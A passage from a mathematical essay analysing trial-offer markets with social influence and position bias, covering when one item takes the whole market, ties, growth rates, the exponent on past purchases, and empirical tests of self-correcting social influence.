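Luck makes the actual total larger or smaller than this, but Janson proves that the total divided by e^(wᵢt) converges, with probability 1, to a random number Gᵢ that is neither zero nor infinite. Gᵢ is the factor by which luck permanently scales the item's total. A few early purchases can double Gᵢ, but once an item has thousands of purchases, a few more or fewer hardly change it.

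For the winner i and any rival k, the ratio of their totals is then close to

(aₖ + dₖ) / (aᵢ + dᵢ) ≈ (Gₖ/Gᵢ) × e^(−(wᵢ − wₖ)t)

The factor due to luck, Gₖ/Gᵢ, is fixed, while the exponential tends to 0, so each rival's share tends to 0. Since there are finitely many rivals, their combined share also tends to 0, which completes the proof.

The argument also closes the gap in the published proof, provided that the winner's luck factor cannot be zero, which Janson shows. A starting stock of x + y behaves like two separate stocks of x and y that grow independently, and the combined luck factor is zero only if both separate factors are zero. The probability of a zero luck factor must therefore have the form e^(−cx), which shrinks as the stock x grows. The same calculation applies at any later time, with the item's current stock as x. Since the stock grows without limit, the probability must be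 0.

Losing items also grow exponentially in alarm time, so B keeps selling forever and its total has no upper limit. Its share of all sales keeps shrinking, but when the two values of w are close, it can take a very large number of purchases for that share to become small.

### When position overrides quality

In the two-item market, the ranking alone decides which item wins. When A is ranked first, it has the higher w and wins, even though only 30 per cent of the people who try it buy it, compared with 50 per cent for B. When B is ranked first, w is 0.40 for B and 0.12 for A, so B, the better item, wins.

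With the wrong order, the popularity signal also lowers sales instead of raising them. With A on top, the probability that a visitor buys something starts at 0.367 and falls to A's quality, 0.3, as A's share approaches 1. If the site had hidden the counts, the probability would have stayed at 0.367. With B on top, it rises from 0.433 to 0.5.

In general, a worse item i beats a better item j exactly when vᵢqᵢ > vⱼqⱼ, or

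vᵢ / vⱼ > qⱼ / qᵢ

The worse item can win only if its visibility advantage is larger than the better item's quality advantage. In the example, the top slot is twice as visible as the bottom one, so B could win from the bottom only if its quality were more than twice A's, or above 0.6.

A longer list offers more extreme cases. Maldonado lists the values used to simulate a 50-song market modelled on MusicLab. The songs' qualities range from 0.8 down to 0.086. Visibility falls from 0.83 in the top slot to 0.10 about two-thirds of the way down, then rises to 0.22 in the last slot.

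A small mistake at the top of this list doesn't always change which song wins. Suppose the platform ranks the songs by quality but swaps the best two, whose qualities are 0.8 and 0.72. The best song, now in the second slot, has a w of 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.600. The second-best song, now in the first slot, has a w of 0.83 × 0.72, or 0.598, so the best song still wins narrowly. If the best song slips to the third slot, its w is only 0.552 and it loses.

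With larger changes, a platform could make almost any song the winner. Suppose it puts the second-worst song, with a quality of 0.114, in the top slot and arranges the others with better songs in less visible slots. The top song then has a w of 0.095, and no other song has more than 0.085. Any better song would also win if it were put on top in the same way. Only the worst song cannot win, because its w is 0.072 even in the top slot, and the best song has at least 0.080 in any slot. A fixed order that ignores quality, such as an alphabetical one, can therefore have a perfectly predictable winner that few people like.

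### Ties

If several items share the highest w, together they take the whole market, but chance decides how they divide it. Their totals all grow at the same exponential rate, so the exponentials cancel, and with two tied items the share of item 1 tends to

G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)

In Janson's result, expressed in the market's units, each luck factor Gᵢ has a gamma distribution with shape parameter aᵢ. When two items tie, the first item's limiting share has a beta distribution with parameters a₁ and a₂, so its density at a share x is proportional to x^(a₁ − 1) × (1 − x)^(a₂ − 1). If each item's appeal is worth one purchase, both exponents are 0 and every share is equally likely, as in the 1923 urn. When more than two items tie, each one's share has a beta distribution whose second parameter is the sum of the other tied items' appeals.

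Van Hentenryck and colleagues' preprint gives different parameters, a₁/q and a₂/q, for two items of equal quality and equal visibility. These would be correct if each purchase added q to a + d, but in the model each purchase adds 1. (In the urn, the starting amount and the amount added by each purchase are both proportional to q, so q cancels.) To check this with two purchases, suppose both appeals are 1 and both qualities are 0.1. The chance that the first two purchases are both of item 1 is 1/2 × 2/3, or 0.33. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1 gives the same number, while the preprint's parameters of 10 and 10 give 0.26.

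The error greatly understates how often one item takes nearly all of a tied market. In this example, one of the two items ends up with more than 90 per cent of the market in a fifth of cases. With the preprint's parameters, the probability would be less than 1 in 100,000.

The published version says only that the limit follows a beta distribution and gives no parameters. It also describes the tie as one between products of the same highest quality, but their visibilities matter too. Two equally good songs in slots with visibilities of 0.8 and 0.4 are not tied, because the upper one has twice the w and takes the whole market. Maldonado's thesis makes another mistake about ties, concluding "by symmetry" that tied items must have equal shares at a resting point. Any division of the market between them is a resting point, because each tied item's chance of the next purchase then equals its current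 share.

Appeal has a lasting effect when songs tie, but not when a market has a unique winner. If two songs tied under a fixed ranking and each had an appeal of 4, about the average in MusicLab's column, each song's final share would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If each had an appeal of 19, as in the grid, the standard deviation would be 8 points.

Exact ties are unlikely when quality can take any value, but near-ties, such as the two best songs in the swapped list above (0.600 and 0.598), can look like ties for a long time.

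### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a fixed catalogue, but we can apply it again after a single item arrives late, counting all existing purchases as appeal. The new item eventually takes over if it has some appeal and a higher w than the current leader, and the leader keeps the market if the new item's w is lower. Inserting the new item may push others into less visible slots, so the comparison has to use the new positions.

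If new items keep arriving, the leader's share may not tend to 1. *The dominating colour of an infinite Pólya urn model* (2015) analyses an urn in which each drawn ball either gains a copy of itself, with probability p, or is replaced by a ball of a new colour. In alarm time, a surviving colour grows at the rate p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, while the whole urn grows at the rate p. With p = 0.9, these rates are 0.8 and 0.9, so every colour's share tends to 0. The comparison with a shop is loose, because a new product does not erase past sales. But if new releases always get, say, a twentieth of all purchases, the leader's share cannot tend to 1 in a shop either.

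Berbeglia and colleagues allow both appeal and quality to change with the purchase counts, within fixed bounds. An item is then certain to win if its w at its lowest quality is above every rival's w at that rival's highest quality. They use this to extend the theorem to buyers with differing tastes, with an item's average quality replacing q.

This version also helps if high counts make listeners more willing to download a song after hearing it, a possibility MusicLab leaves open. The download rate of "This Upcoming Winter" was about 1.46 times as high in the worlds where people played it most as in the others. Suppose popularity alone could raise any song's quality by that much. A song would still be certain to win if its w were more than 1.46 times that of every rival when all have low counts. For a smaller lead, the theorem gives no guarantee, and early luck might decide the winner.

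If quality changes permanently, the item with the highest w after the change becomes the winner. Suppose A has a million purchases under a fixed ranking and then goes out of date, so that its w drops below B's. B will eventually get nearly all the demand, however small its share is when A's w drops.

For one item's share to tend to 1, the purchase counts must never expire. Many charts count only the past week's or month's sales, and in such a chart appeal never becomes negligible. Suppose only the last 100 purchases count, each item's appeal is worth one purchase, and A is on top. Even if all 100 were of A, the chance that the next purchase is of B would be 0.20 / (0.24 × 101 + 0.20), or about 0.8 per cent. B's chance can never be lower than this, so A's share cannot tend to 1. A shorter window raises this minimum, to about 7 per cent if only the last ten purchases count.

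An item must also start with some appeal to win, but any positive amount is enough. With neither appeal nor purchases, it has no chance of a first trial, so it never sells, however good it is. In the earlier example with three products, the best one starts with by far the lowest appeal, 0.01. Under the quality ranking, its w is 0.56, against 0.10 and 0.001 for the others. It gets the first purchase only about a third of the time, but it wins in the end with probability 1. Likewise, an item that the site never shows has v = 0 and can't win, whatever its quality.

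Finally, influence must be proportional to purchases. If influence grows more slowly or more quickly than purchases, an item's growth rate is no longer constant in alarm time, and the long-run outcome can differ.

### Visitors who try several items

The basic model gives each visitor a single trial. *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* lets her continue after declining an item. In this version, cᵢ is the probability that someone who tries item i both declines it and continues. The paper's main example is cᵢ = ρ × qᵢ^s × (1 − qᵢ), where ρ sets the general tendency to continue and s sets how strongly that tendency depends on quality. The idea is that a good item makes people more hopeful about the rest of the list, even if they don't buy it.

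If pᵢ is the chance of trying item i, the expected number of purchases per visitor, now written λ*, satisfies

λ* = Σᵢ pᵢ(qᵢ + cᵢλ*)

because a visitor who continues is in the same situation as one who has just arrived. Solving for λ* gives

λ* = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ / (1 − Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ)

This is also the efficiency of an ordinary one-trial market in which item i has quality qᵢ/(1 − cᵢ) and its total aᵢ + dᵢ is multiplied by 1 − cᵢ. These adjustments cancel when quality is multiplied by the total, so the next-purchase formula does not change. The winner under a static ranking also stays the same.

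In the two-item market with A on top, setting ρ = 1 and s = 1 makes c equal to 0.21 for A and 0.25 for B. The first visitor buys something with probability 0.472 instead of 0.367, but the first purchase is still of A with probability 0.545, and A again takes the whole market. With these values of ρ and s, continued search cannot raise the efficiency of a given order by more than a third, because q(1 − q) is at most a quarter.

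This result depends on the unrealistic assumption that a visitor who continues chooses from the full list again, with the same probabilities as before. She may therefore try the very item she has just declined. If A has 99 per cent of the purchases, nearly all second trials are also of A.

The outcome changes if people skip items they have already declined. Suppose A has almost the whole market, so nearly every visitor tries it first, and three in ten buy it. If half of the others then try B, and half of those buy it, B sells to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 of all visitors, or 17.5 per cent. B then gets 37 per cent of new purchases even though its share is close to zero, so A's share cannot tend to 1. MusicLab participants typically played several songs and could download more than one, so for a site like that the single-winner theorem is most reliable when most visitors stop after one trial.

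## What is predictable, and how long the prediction takes to come true

Van Hentenryck and colleagues call a market under the quality ranking "completely predictable at the limit". "Predictable" could mean that the same item would win every time we ran the market. It could also mean that someone who knows the visibilities and qualities can name the winner before the first visitor arrives. Or it could mean that a forecaster can tell what share each item will have on a given date.

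If a single item has the highest visibility-weighted quality, w, the single-winner theorem guarantees that this item wins in every run. The winner's share tends to 1, but the theorem doesn't predict what the share will be at any given time. A share of 30 per cent after a million purchases would be consistent with the theorem.

The platform can sometimes identify the eventual winner after fairly few trials. In the two-item market with A on top, w is 0.24 for A and 0.20 for B. If the platform knows the visibilities, the expected gap between its estimates of w is twice the gap's standard error after about 440 trials of each item. The platform needs more trials when two items are nearly tied. It would need about 160,000 trials of each to tell apart the two best songs in the 50-song list after they swap places. Even that many trials would take little time compared with the winner's takeover of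 the market.

### The growth law

Call an item's appeal plus its purchases its stock, n. In alarm time, item k's stock is eventually close to Gₖ × e^(wₖt), where Gₖ is its luck factor. Nobody can observe alarm time, but we can eliminate it. Let item 1 be the one with the highest w. Its stock is close to G₁ × e^(w₁t), so t is about ln(n₁/G₁) / w₁. Putting this into the expression for item k gives

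nₖ ≈ C × n₁^(wₖ/w₁), with C = Gₖ / G₁^(wₖ/w₁)

Dividing both sides by n₁ gives the rival's odds against the winner:

nₖ / n₁ ≈ C × n₁^−(1 − wₖ/w₁)

The rival's odds therefore shrink only as a power of the winner's stock, and the exponent is small when the two values of w are close. Altszyler and colleagues derive the same relation for two items from differential equations that leave out chance, so their C depends only on the appeals. Janson proves the relation with chance included, in which case C varies between runs of the market but the exponent does not.

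With A on top, wₖ/w₁ is 0.20/0.24, or 5/6, so B's odds fall in inverse proportion to the sixth root of A's stock. Halving them takes 64-fold (2⁶) growth in A's stock, and moving from even odds to nine to one in A's favour takes about 530,000-fold (9⁶) growth. If each item's appeal is worth one purchase and neither item benefits from luck, A has by then sold about 530,000 copies and B about 59,000, to nearly two million visitors.

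| Market | w of winner and runner-up | Growth of winner's stock that halves the runner-up's odds | Growth that takes the odds from even to 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items, B on top | 0.40 and 0.12 | 2.7-fold | 23-fold |
| 50 songs, quality ranking | 0.66 and 0.54 | 41-fold | 130,000-fold |
| Two items, A on top | 0.24 and 0.20 | 64-fold | 530,000-fold |
| 50 songs, best two swapped | 0.600 and 0.598 | about 10⁷⁵-fold | about 10²³⁹-fold |

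When B is ranked first, the prediction comes true within the life of an ordinary product. In the 50-song market, the second-best song keeps a substantial share for a very long time even when the songs are ranked in the correct order. If the platform swaps the two best songs, the theorem still predicts which song will win, but this would take longer than any real market could last.

### Early luck

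The growth law would forecast shares well if we knew C, which depends on appeal and early luck. The luck factor G has a gamma distribution with shape a, the appeal measured in purchases, so its standard deviation is its mean divided by √a. The standard deviation is therefore 100 per cent of the mean for an appeal of 1, 50 per cent for an appeal of 4, as in MusicLab's column, and 23 per cent for an appeal of 19, as in its grid. Higher appeal makes the shares easier to forecast, even though it has no effect on which item wins.

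Altszyler and colleagues simulated the two-item market 10,000 times for each of several settings. When both appeals were worth one purchase and one product had 0.8 times the quality of the other, the weaker product was still ahead after 1,000 purchases in 20 per cent of runs. Its mean share was 28 per cent, while the growth law without luck gives about 21 per cent. The law generally matched the median of the simulations better than the mean, because the weaker product gets a large early lead in a minority of runs, which raises the mean.

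Janson's results show that the average of C is infinite if the winner's starting appeal is worth less than wₖ/w₁ of a purchase, because in rare runs the winner stays tiny for an extremely long time. The earlier example of three products meets this condition, since the best one starts with an appeal of 0.01. When the average is infinite, an average over simulated runs is a poor forecast of any one market.

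For the market with A on top, we can use the gamma distributions of the two luck factors to calculate how often B leads. If both appeals are worth one purchase, B leads in about 23 per cent of markets after 1,000 purchases and in about 7 per cent after a million. If the site hid the counts, B would lead in only about one market in 500 after 1,000 purchases. The popularity signal makes the final winner certain to dominate, but it also makes the wrong item much more likely to lead for a long time.

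Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, studied how long such a lead can last. They define the end of a contest as the last moment at which two items are tied. When the items differ in w, the probability that the contest lasts beyond t purchases falls no faster than

t^−((w₁/wₖ − 1) × a₁)

With A on top and an appeal worth one purchase, the exponent is −0.2. Multiplying the number of purchases by ten then divides the probability by about 1.6 at most. The stronger item's appeal appears in the exponent because when a contest is long, this item has usually had a bad start. The weaker item's appeal has much less effect. In one of the paper's simulated markets, where w₁ was 1.1 times wₖ, the stronger item took the lead for good only after 69,426 purchases. With the same random numbers and a ratio of 1.2, it won quickly.

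A slight advantage can make a long contest more likely than no advantage at all. Whichever of two equal items gets well ahead early usually stays ahead, but if one item is slightly stronger, every early lead of the weaker one must eventually reverse, which can take very long. Jiang and colleagues call this effect the "struggle of the fittest". When the stronger item's appeal is worth one purchase, it happens for any ratio of w below 1.5.

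With A on top and equal appeals, the two items tie at most 11 times on average, however long the contest lasts. An item that has led for a year may therefore still not be the eventual winner, and a lack of lead changes is weak evidence that the market is near its limit.

The shares become easier to forecast once the market has a history. Suppose B leads A by 60 to 20, counting appeal as purchases. A catches up when its stock has grown by a factor of k, where 20k = 60k^(5/6), which gives k = 3⁶, or 729. Each item would then have about 14,600, but luck could easily change that figure by a factor of four in either direction. If B leads by 6,000 to 2,000, the same calculation gives about 1.46 million each, with a standard deviation of only about 14 per cent. A forecaster can then predict the date of the reversal quite well, provided that w stays the same for another 2.9 million purchases.

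### Appeal against quality

Over a finite horizon, a weaker item can make up for low quality with high appeal, for example through advertising. Altszyler and colleagues found that how much appeal it needs depends on the length of the horizon. While purchases are few compared with appeal, the odds between two items stay close to the ratio of their w × a values. An item with half the quality then needs twice the appeal, so the trade-off is linear.

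Over longer periods, the growth law applies. Setting the two stocks equal, each at half the total N, and ignoring luck gives the appeal that the weaker item needs to be level at that point:

aₖ = (N/2)^(1 − wₖ/w₁) × a₁^(wₖ/w₁)

The quality ratio is now in the exponent. Each equal step down in quality multiplies the appeal an item needs to compensate, which is why the paper calls the long-run trade-off logarithmic. The table shows how much appeal the weaker item needs in the two-item market if the stronger item's appeal is worth one purchase.

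| When the weaker item is to be level | A on top: appeal B needs | B on top: appeal A needs |
|---|---|---|
| At the first purchase | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| When the stocks total 1,000 | 2.8 | 78 |
| When the stocks total 1,000,000 | 8.9 | 9,800 |

When A is on top, advertising could plausibly keep B level with A for a million purchases, because that takes an appeal worth only nine purchases. When B is on top, the worse item would need a campaign worth nearly 10,000 purchases. Altszyler and colleagues conclude that a firm with a long horizon should improve its product, because the marketing would probably cost too much, but that one with a short horizon can improve either quality or appeal. That advice fits a large gap in w better than a small one.

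The short-run result also explains why large appeals make markets easier to forecast. While appeal dominates, each purchase hardly affects the next, so purchases behave almost like independent draws. The standard deviation of an item's share is then about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the item's chance of getting the next purchase and N is now the number of purchases so far. With p = 0.5, that is 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 purchases.

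Van Hentenryck and colleagues offer simulations as evidence of predictability. They ran a 50-song market 400 times, with 20,000 visitors in each run. When appeal and quality were independent, the best song had the most downloads in every run under the quality ranking, and its total varied little. The same was true when the best songs had the lowest appeal. In *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, 40 runs with a million visitors each also varied little when influence was proportional to purchases. These results show that the shares can be forecast for those particular songs, but they don't carry over to a market where each song's appeal counts for only about as much as one purchase, since early luck would then spread the totals widely.

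### A hundred thousand listens

Krumme and colleagues ran their model of MusicLab's sorted column 100 times, each for 100,000 listens, which is 40 times as many as in a typical world of the real experiment. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.69, up from 0.52 in their simulation of the original experiment. Downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens, which suggests that the simulated listeners were playing better songs more often.

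Unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, fell from 0.012 to 0.0083, which is still about 40 per cent of an average song's share. Krumme and colleagues report that it fell to 0.00005 in the simulated worlds without counts, about 1 per cent of the earlier value. This figure seems too low, because sampling noise alone should leave about 0.0008 after so many listens. But even if the correct figure is 0.0008, the worlds with counts differed ten times as much as chance in individual downloads would explain.

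A forecaster who knew only the songs' appeal and quality would therefore have correctly predicted growing inequality but made large errors about individual songs. The simulation isn't a direct test of the single-winner theorem because it sorts songs by downloads instead of keeping a fixed ranking. The result fits the growth law in one respect, since its Gini coefficient of 0.69 is far below the 0.98 of a 48-song market with a single winner.

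### Items that leave before the limit is near

Krumme and colleagues doubt that a real market would reach even several thousand listens in isolation, because new products keep arriving and outside marketing intervenes. Altszyler and colleagues give the example of two firms whose phones will be off the market in about two years. The firm with the better phone gains little from knowing that it would eventually take the whole market.

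The growth law shows how far one item can pull ahead of another in a limited time. Suppose two items start with an appeal of 4 and both leave the market when the winner's stock reaches 10,000, a 2,500-fold increase. Without luck, the winner's stock is then 2,500 to the power 1 − wₖ/w₁ times its rival's. With A on top, the ratio is 3.7 to 1, which gives the winner 79 per cent of the two items' combined stock. With B on top, the ratio is about 240 to 1, which gives the winner more than 99 per cent. A market with a large gap in w can therefore come close to a single winner within one product's life, while the outcome in a market with a small gap mostly reflects appeal, luck and a moderate advantage for the stronger item.

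When items are replaced one at a time, newcomers are at a greater disadvantage because each starts with a small stock. Suppose the incumbent has a stock of a million and a w of 0.12, and the newcomer has a w of 0.40 and an initial appeal equivalent to one purchase. They typically draw level at a stock of about 370 million each. A launch campaign equivalent to 1,000 purchases would lower this to about 19 million. If w is instead 0.20 for the incumbent and 0.24 for the newcomer, a newcomer that starts with one purchase needs a stock of about 10³⁶ to draw level. It will almost certainly have left the market long before then, so an incumbent can keep its lead over a series of better products, each of which would have overtaken it given enough time.

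Models in which the next decision starts from the limit need particular care. In the two-sided market of Zhu and colleagues, creators and the platform enter the next period only after purchase shares have converged. If influence is proportional to purchases, going from even odds to 99 per cent of the market could take about 700-fold growth for B when B is on top, and nearly a trillion-fold growth for A when A is on top.

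## How strongly past purchases must count for one item to take everything

The single-winner theorem assumes that an item with twice the purchases has exactly twice the pull on the next visitor. Real visitors may respond less strongly than that, since 20,000 downloads hardly look twice as impressive as 10,000. They may also respond more strongly, if they only bother with whatever is in the lead. The signal exponent, r, allows for both. The model raises each item's stock n (its appeal plus its purchases) to the power r, so that

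P(next purchase is i) = wᵢnᵢ^r / Σⱼ wⱼnⱼ^r

If two songs are equally good and equally well placed but one has three times the stock of the other, that song is 1.7 times as likely to get the next purchase at r = 0.5 and 5.2 times as likely at r = 1.5. Market shares can replace the stocks in this formula because dividing every stock by the total doesn't change the probabilities.

*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* analyzes how market shares develop in the long run under a static ranking. When r is between 0 and 1, the shares settle at the same values wherever they start. When r = 1, the item with the highest w takes the whole market. When r is above 1, the market is unpredictable and in many cases ends in a monopoly, with early events determining which item wins.

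The alarms that explained the case r = 1 also explain the other two. Item i's alarm now rings at the rate wᵢnᵢ^r. If r is below 1 and we leave out luck, the stock at alarm time t satisfies

nᵢ^(1−r) = aᵢ^(1−r) + (1 − r)wᵢt

The appeal aᵢ contributes a fixed amount, which the growing term eventually swamps. What remains is proportional to wᵢt, so item i's share tends to

wᵢ^(1/(1−r)) / Σⱼ wⱼ^(1/(1−r))

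In the two-item market with A on top, w is 0.24 for A and 0.20 for B, a ratio of 1.2. At r = 0.5 the power is 2, and the market settles at 59 per cent for A and 41 per cent for B. At r = 0.75 the power is 4 and the split is 67 to 33. At r = 0.9 the power is 10 and the split is 86 to 14. In all three cases, both items keep selling at a steady share forever.

If r is above 1, the same calculation gives a stock that becomes infinite at a finite alarm time, 1/((r − 1)wᵢaᵢ^(r−1)). The item whose stock becomes infinite first takes the market. A larger starting stock brings this time forward, so a weaker item can win with a big enough head start. Without luck, B beats A at r = 1.5 if B starts with more than 1.2², or 1.44, times A's stock, which means B holds more than about 59 per cent of the total.

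### An equation for the shares

Write φᵢ for item i's share of the total stock N, and pᵢ for its chance of getting the next purchase. One purchase changes φᵢ by (pᵢ − φᵢ)/(N + 1) on average. Measured against s = ln N, so that s rises by one whenever the total grows 2.7-fold, this becomes

dφᵢ/ds = pᵢ − φᵢ

It helps to rewrite the equation using an item's pull per unit of share, gᵢ = wᵢφᵢ^(r−1). Let ḡ be the average of these pulls, weighted by share. Then pᵢ = φᵢgᵢ/ḡ, and

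dφᵢ/ds = φᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)/ḡ

An item gains share exactly when its g is above the average. When r = 1, g equals w and stays the same however large the item's share becomes. When r is below 1, g falls as the item's share grows, which slows further growth. It also rises without limit as the share approaches zero, so an item that has almost vanished always recovers. When r is above 1, g rises as the item's share grows, so gaining share helps the item gain more.

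The market is at rest when every item that still has a share has the same g. For r = 1.5 in the two-item market, this happens when B has 59 per cent and A has 41. B needs the larger share because its w is lower. This rest point is unstable, because if either item gains one more percentage point, its g rises above the other's and it keeps gaining until it takes over.

These rest points also describe the random market in the long run, because its steps shrink just as they do at r = 1. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) restate the precise theorem in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*. The random shares converge with probability 1 if some quantity always moves in one direction along the solutions of the equation, which prevents the shares from cycling. Under mild technical conditions, every stable rest point has a positive probability of being the limit, while the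 probability of converging to an unstable one is zero.

Here ḡ itself is such a quantity. Differentiating it gives

dḡ/ds = (r/ḡ) × (the variance of g across items, weighted by share)

which is never negative. When r is above 1, moving a little share between any two items that are at rest raises ḡ, and the market can't go back down to where it was. This is true whether all the items share the market or only a few of them do.

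In the second case, 50 songs give over a thousand rest points at which just two songs divide the market and the other 48 have nothing. Maldonado and colleagues do not prove that every such partly shared market is unstable, so they claim a monopoly only "in many cases". Gottfried and Grosskinsky close this gap with a theorem that does not use the share equation. An alarm that rings at the rate wk^r when the stock is k takes 1/(wk^r) on average to ring again. If r is above 1, the sum of these waiting times over all k is finite, so some item makes infinitely many sales while every rival has made only finitely many. A single item therefore ends up with the whole market with probability 1 if r is above 1, and not otherwise.

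"Monopoly" here is stronger than in the theorem for r = 1, where losing items keep selling forever, though more and more rarely. When r is above 1, every item except the winner eventually stops selling. For example, if each item's appeal is worth one purchase, r is 1.5 and neither item is lucky, B's stock never exceeds 36.

### Who wins when r is above 1

Without luck, equal appeals at r = 1.5 always give the market to A, but with luck B can take it. The waiting times between rings are independent random numbers, so we can use their distributions to calculate the chance that B's alarm runs away first. If each appeal is worth one purchase, B takes the entire market in about 37 per cent of cases at r = 1.5 and about 41 per cent at r = 2. Both figures are not far below its 45 per cent chance of making the first sale.

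Nobody can confidently predict at the start which of two equal items will win, but the winner becomes much easier to predict once the market has some history. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a result that gives the leader's chance of winning when the stocks are large. At r = 1.5, a lead of 105 to 95 gives the leader a chance of roughly 84 per cent, and so does a lead of 10,050 to 9,950. In a market of 20,000 purchases, a lead of one percentage point is close to decisive.

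The last rival can still take a long time to stop selling. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) examines the rare markets where this happens very late. In those markets, if the winner's exponent is much larger than the loser's, the loser typically makes most of the early sales and then suddenly stops selling. When the exponents are equal, as they are here, the loser can still sell occasionally after the winner is far ahead.

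### Is r = 1 a knife edge?

An obvious objection to the single-winner theorem is that it holds only when the exponent r is exactly 1. Human behaviour is unlikely to match that value exactly, and at 0.99 the conclusion is false.

Influence has to be proportional to purchases only when the counts are large, so a weight of k + 10 still counts as linear. Gottfried and Grosskinsky also identify weights that grow slightly faster than k, such as k × ln k. With these weights, one item's share tends to 1 even though the losing items keep selling forever, and the item with the highest w still wins. But the group includes no power of k with an exponent other than 1, so the objection still needs a better answer.

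The outcomes change smoothly as past purchases count more strongly. The table uses the market with A on top and each item's appeal worth one purchase. The shares leave out luck, which the last column includes.

| r | A's share when stocks total 1,000 | A's share when stocks total 1,000,000 | A's share in the limit | Chance that B takes the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 59% | 0 |
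| 0.75 | 64% | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 79% | 86% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 91% | 100% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 81% | 98% | 100% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 97% | over 99.9% | 100% | 37% |

No column jumps at r = 1. At r = 0.99, A's limiting share is already within about one part in 80 million of the whole market. As r falls towards 1, B's chance of taking the market falls towards zero. After 1,000 purchases, moving r from 0.9 to 1.1 changes A's share by 11 percentage points, a difference that early luck could easily hide.

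The exact value of the exponent r matters even less when the gap in w is large. With B on top, w is 0.40 for B and 0.12 for A. B's limiting share is then 92 per cent at r = 0.5 and 99 per cent at r = 0.75, so a market can be close to a monopoly even when r is well below 1.

The objection is a serious one when items are nearly tied. After the platform swaps the two best songs in the 50-song list, their values of w are 0.600 and 0.598. The stronger song ends up with 51 per cent of their joint sales at r = 0.9 and 58 per cent at r = 0.99. At r = 1 it gets everything, though only after an extremely long time. When two items are exactly tied, the outcome changes abruptly at r = 1. They split the market evenly if r is below 1 and in random proportions if r is 1, and one of them ends up with nothing if r is above 1.

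Maldonado and colleagues report from agent-based simulations that convergence is fast when r is between 0 and 1, but this fits low values of r better than high ones. Near the division where market shares settle, the gap between two items' current log-odds and the final value shrinks in proportion to N^−(1−r), where N is the size of the market. To halve the gap, the market must grow 4-fold at r = 0.5, 16-fold at r = 0.75 and about 1,000-fold at r = 0.9. When r is below 0.5, sampling noise shrinks more slowly than this gap. According to a criterion that Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite, two equal items then swap the lead forever, whereas above 0.5 the lead changes only finitely many times.

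### A threshold that depends on the items

A power of the purchase count is one way to describe influence, and the threshold at 1 belongs to that choice of formula. Ceyhan, Mousavi and Saberi (2011), in *Social Influence and Evolution of Market Share*, had earlier used a logit in which an item's market share adds directly to its utility. The share then works exponentially, with a weight of the form

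wᵢ × e^(Jφᵢ)

where J is the strength of social influence. They prove that the shares converge, that inequality increases with social influence and that strong enough influence produces a monopoly.

The exponential model responds to differences in share, while the power model responds to ratios. Suppose a song goes from 2 to 4 per cent of the market. Its weight doubles in the power model with r = 1, but rises by only 8 per cent in the exponential model with J = 4. Influence in the exponential model is therefore weak while all the songs are small and becomes strong once one is large.

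We can find the threshold numerically for the two-item market with A on top. Wherever the market starts, A settles at 59 per cent when J = 1 and at 80 per cent when J = 2. A second stable division, with B in the lead, appears only when J passes about 2.56. At J = 4, either A ends with about 98 per cent or B ends with about 97. A larger gap between the items raises the threshold. *The marginal majority effect*, by Gelastopoulos and colleagues, uses the same curve for two options that people choose 60 to 40 when they are equally popular, and puts the threshold at about 3.

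In the power model, by contrast, a big enough early lead can keep a better item out whenever r exceeds 1, however large the gap in w. The exponential model also never quite reaches a full monopoly in this example, because an item with no sales still has the weight w. So how strong influence must be depends on how it varies with popularity, which has to be measured.

### Self-correcting dynamics

In *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes*, van de Rijt tests whether a worse option can stay ahead by comparing its share of past choices, x, with the probability that the next person chooses it, f(x). The test doesn't need a formula for f(x). The worse option can hold a majority only if f(x) is at least x at some share above one half. If 95 per cent of early choosers picked it but only 55 per cent of the next group do, its share falls, the following group sees less support for it,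 and it loses its lead.

Van de Rijt applied this test to six earlier experiments that had each found a significant effect of social information. In Solomon Asch's line-matching study, 37 per cent of answers followed a unanimous group that was plainly wrong. This is strong evidence of conformity, but the error would sustain itself only if the figure were 100 per cent. When one other person gave the right answer, it fell to 9 per cent.

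The MusicLab results suggest the same. When the researchers inverted the download counts, the swap put the worse song ahead in 20 of 24 pairs. The better song in each of those 20 pairs then gained ground in both inverted worlds. For the original experiments, van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an early and a late half and compared both with the songs' popularity in the independent condition. The rank correlation rose from the early half to the late half in all eight worlds with the grid, from 0.57–0.69 to 0.73–0.81, and in seven of the eight worlds with the sorted column.

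In a new experiment, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online to choose between two options in seven questions about topics such as wallpaper, music and imaginary election candidates. He falsely showed the less popular option starting with about 93 per cent of the choices. The first 100 people chose it about half the time. By the end, the better option had a majority in all seven questions.

This is good evidence against an exponent well above 1 in these settings. It is much weaker evidence against r = 1, because a better item also recovers at r = 1. The single-winner theorem describes this self-correction continuing until the better item takes over.

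To separate r = 1 from smaller values, we need the size of the response. If two options are equally good and their counts differ by a factor R, the power model predicts that choices differ by a factor R^r. Several of the results that van de Rijt collected allow a rough estimate:

| Setting | Signal | Response | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online petitions | Over a million signatures against fewer than 100 | 67% sign, against 62% | Below 0.01 |
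| Crowdfunding projects | Four initial donations against one | 1.91 times as many later donations | About 0.5 |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | Wrong urn's share of earlier guesses rises from 64% to 90% | Its share of new guesses rises from 57% to 77% | About 0.6 |
| Van de Rijt's seven questions | Inferior option starts at 93% | About 50% choose it, against 37% without counts | 0.2 to 0.35 |

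All four estimates are below 1, but they are crude, and the crowdfunding difference was not statistically significant. A more serious problem is that these people mostly had every option in front of them. In a trial-offer market, the count has its effect earlier, when a visitor facing 48 unknown songs decides which one to play.

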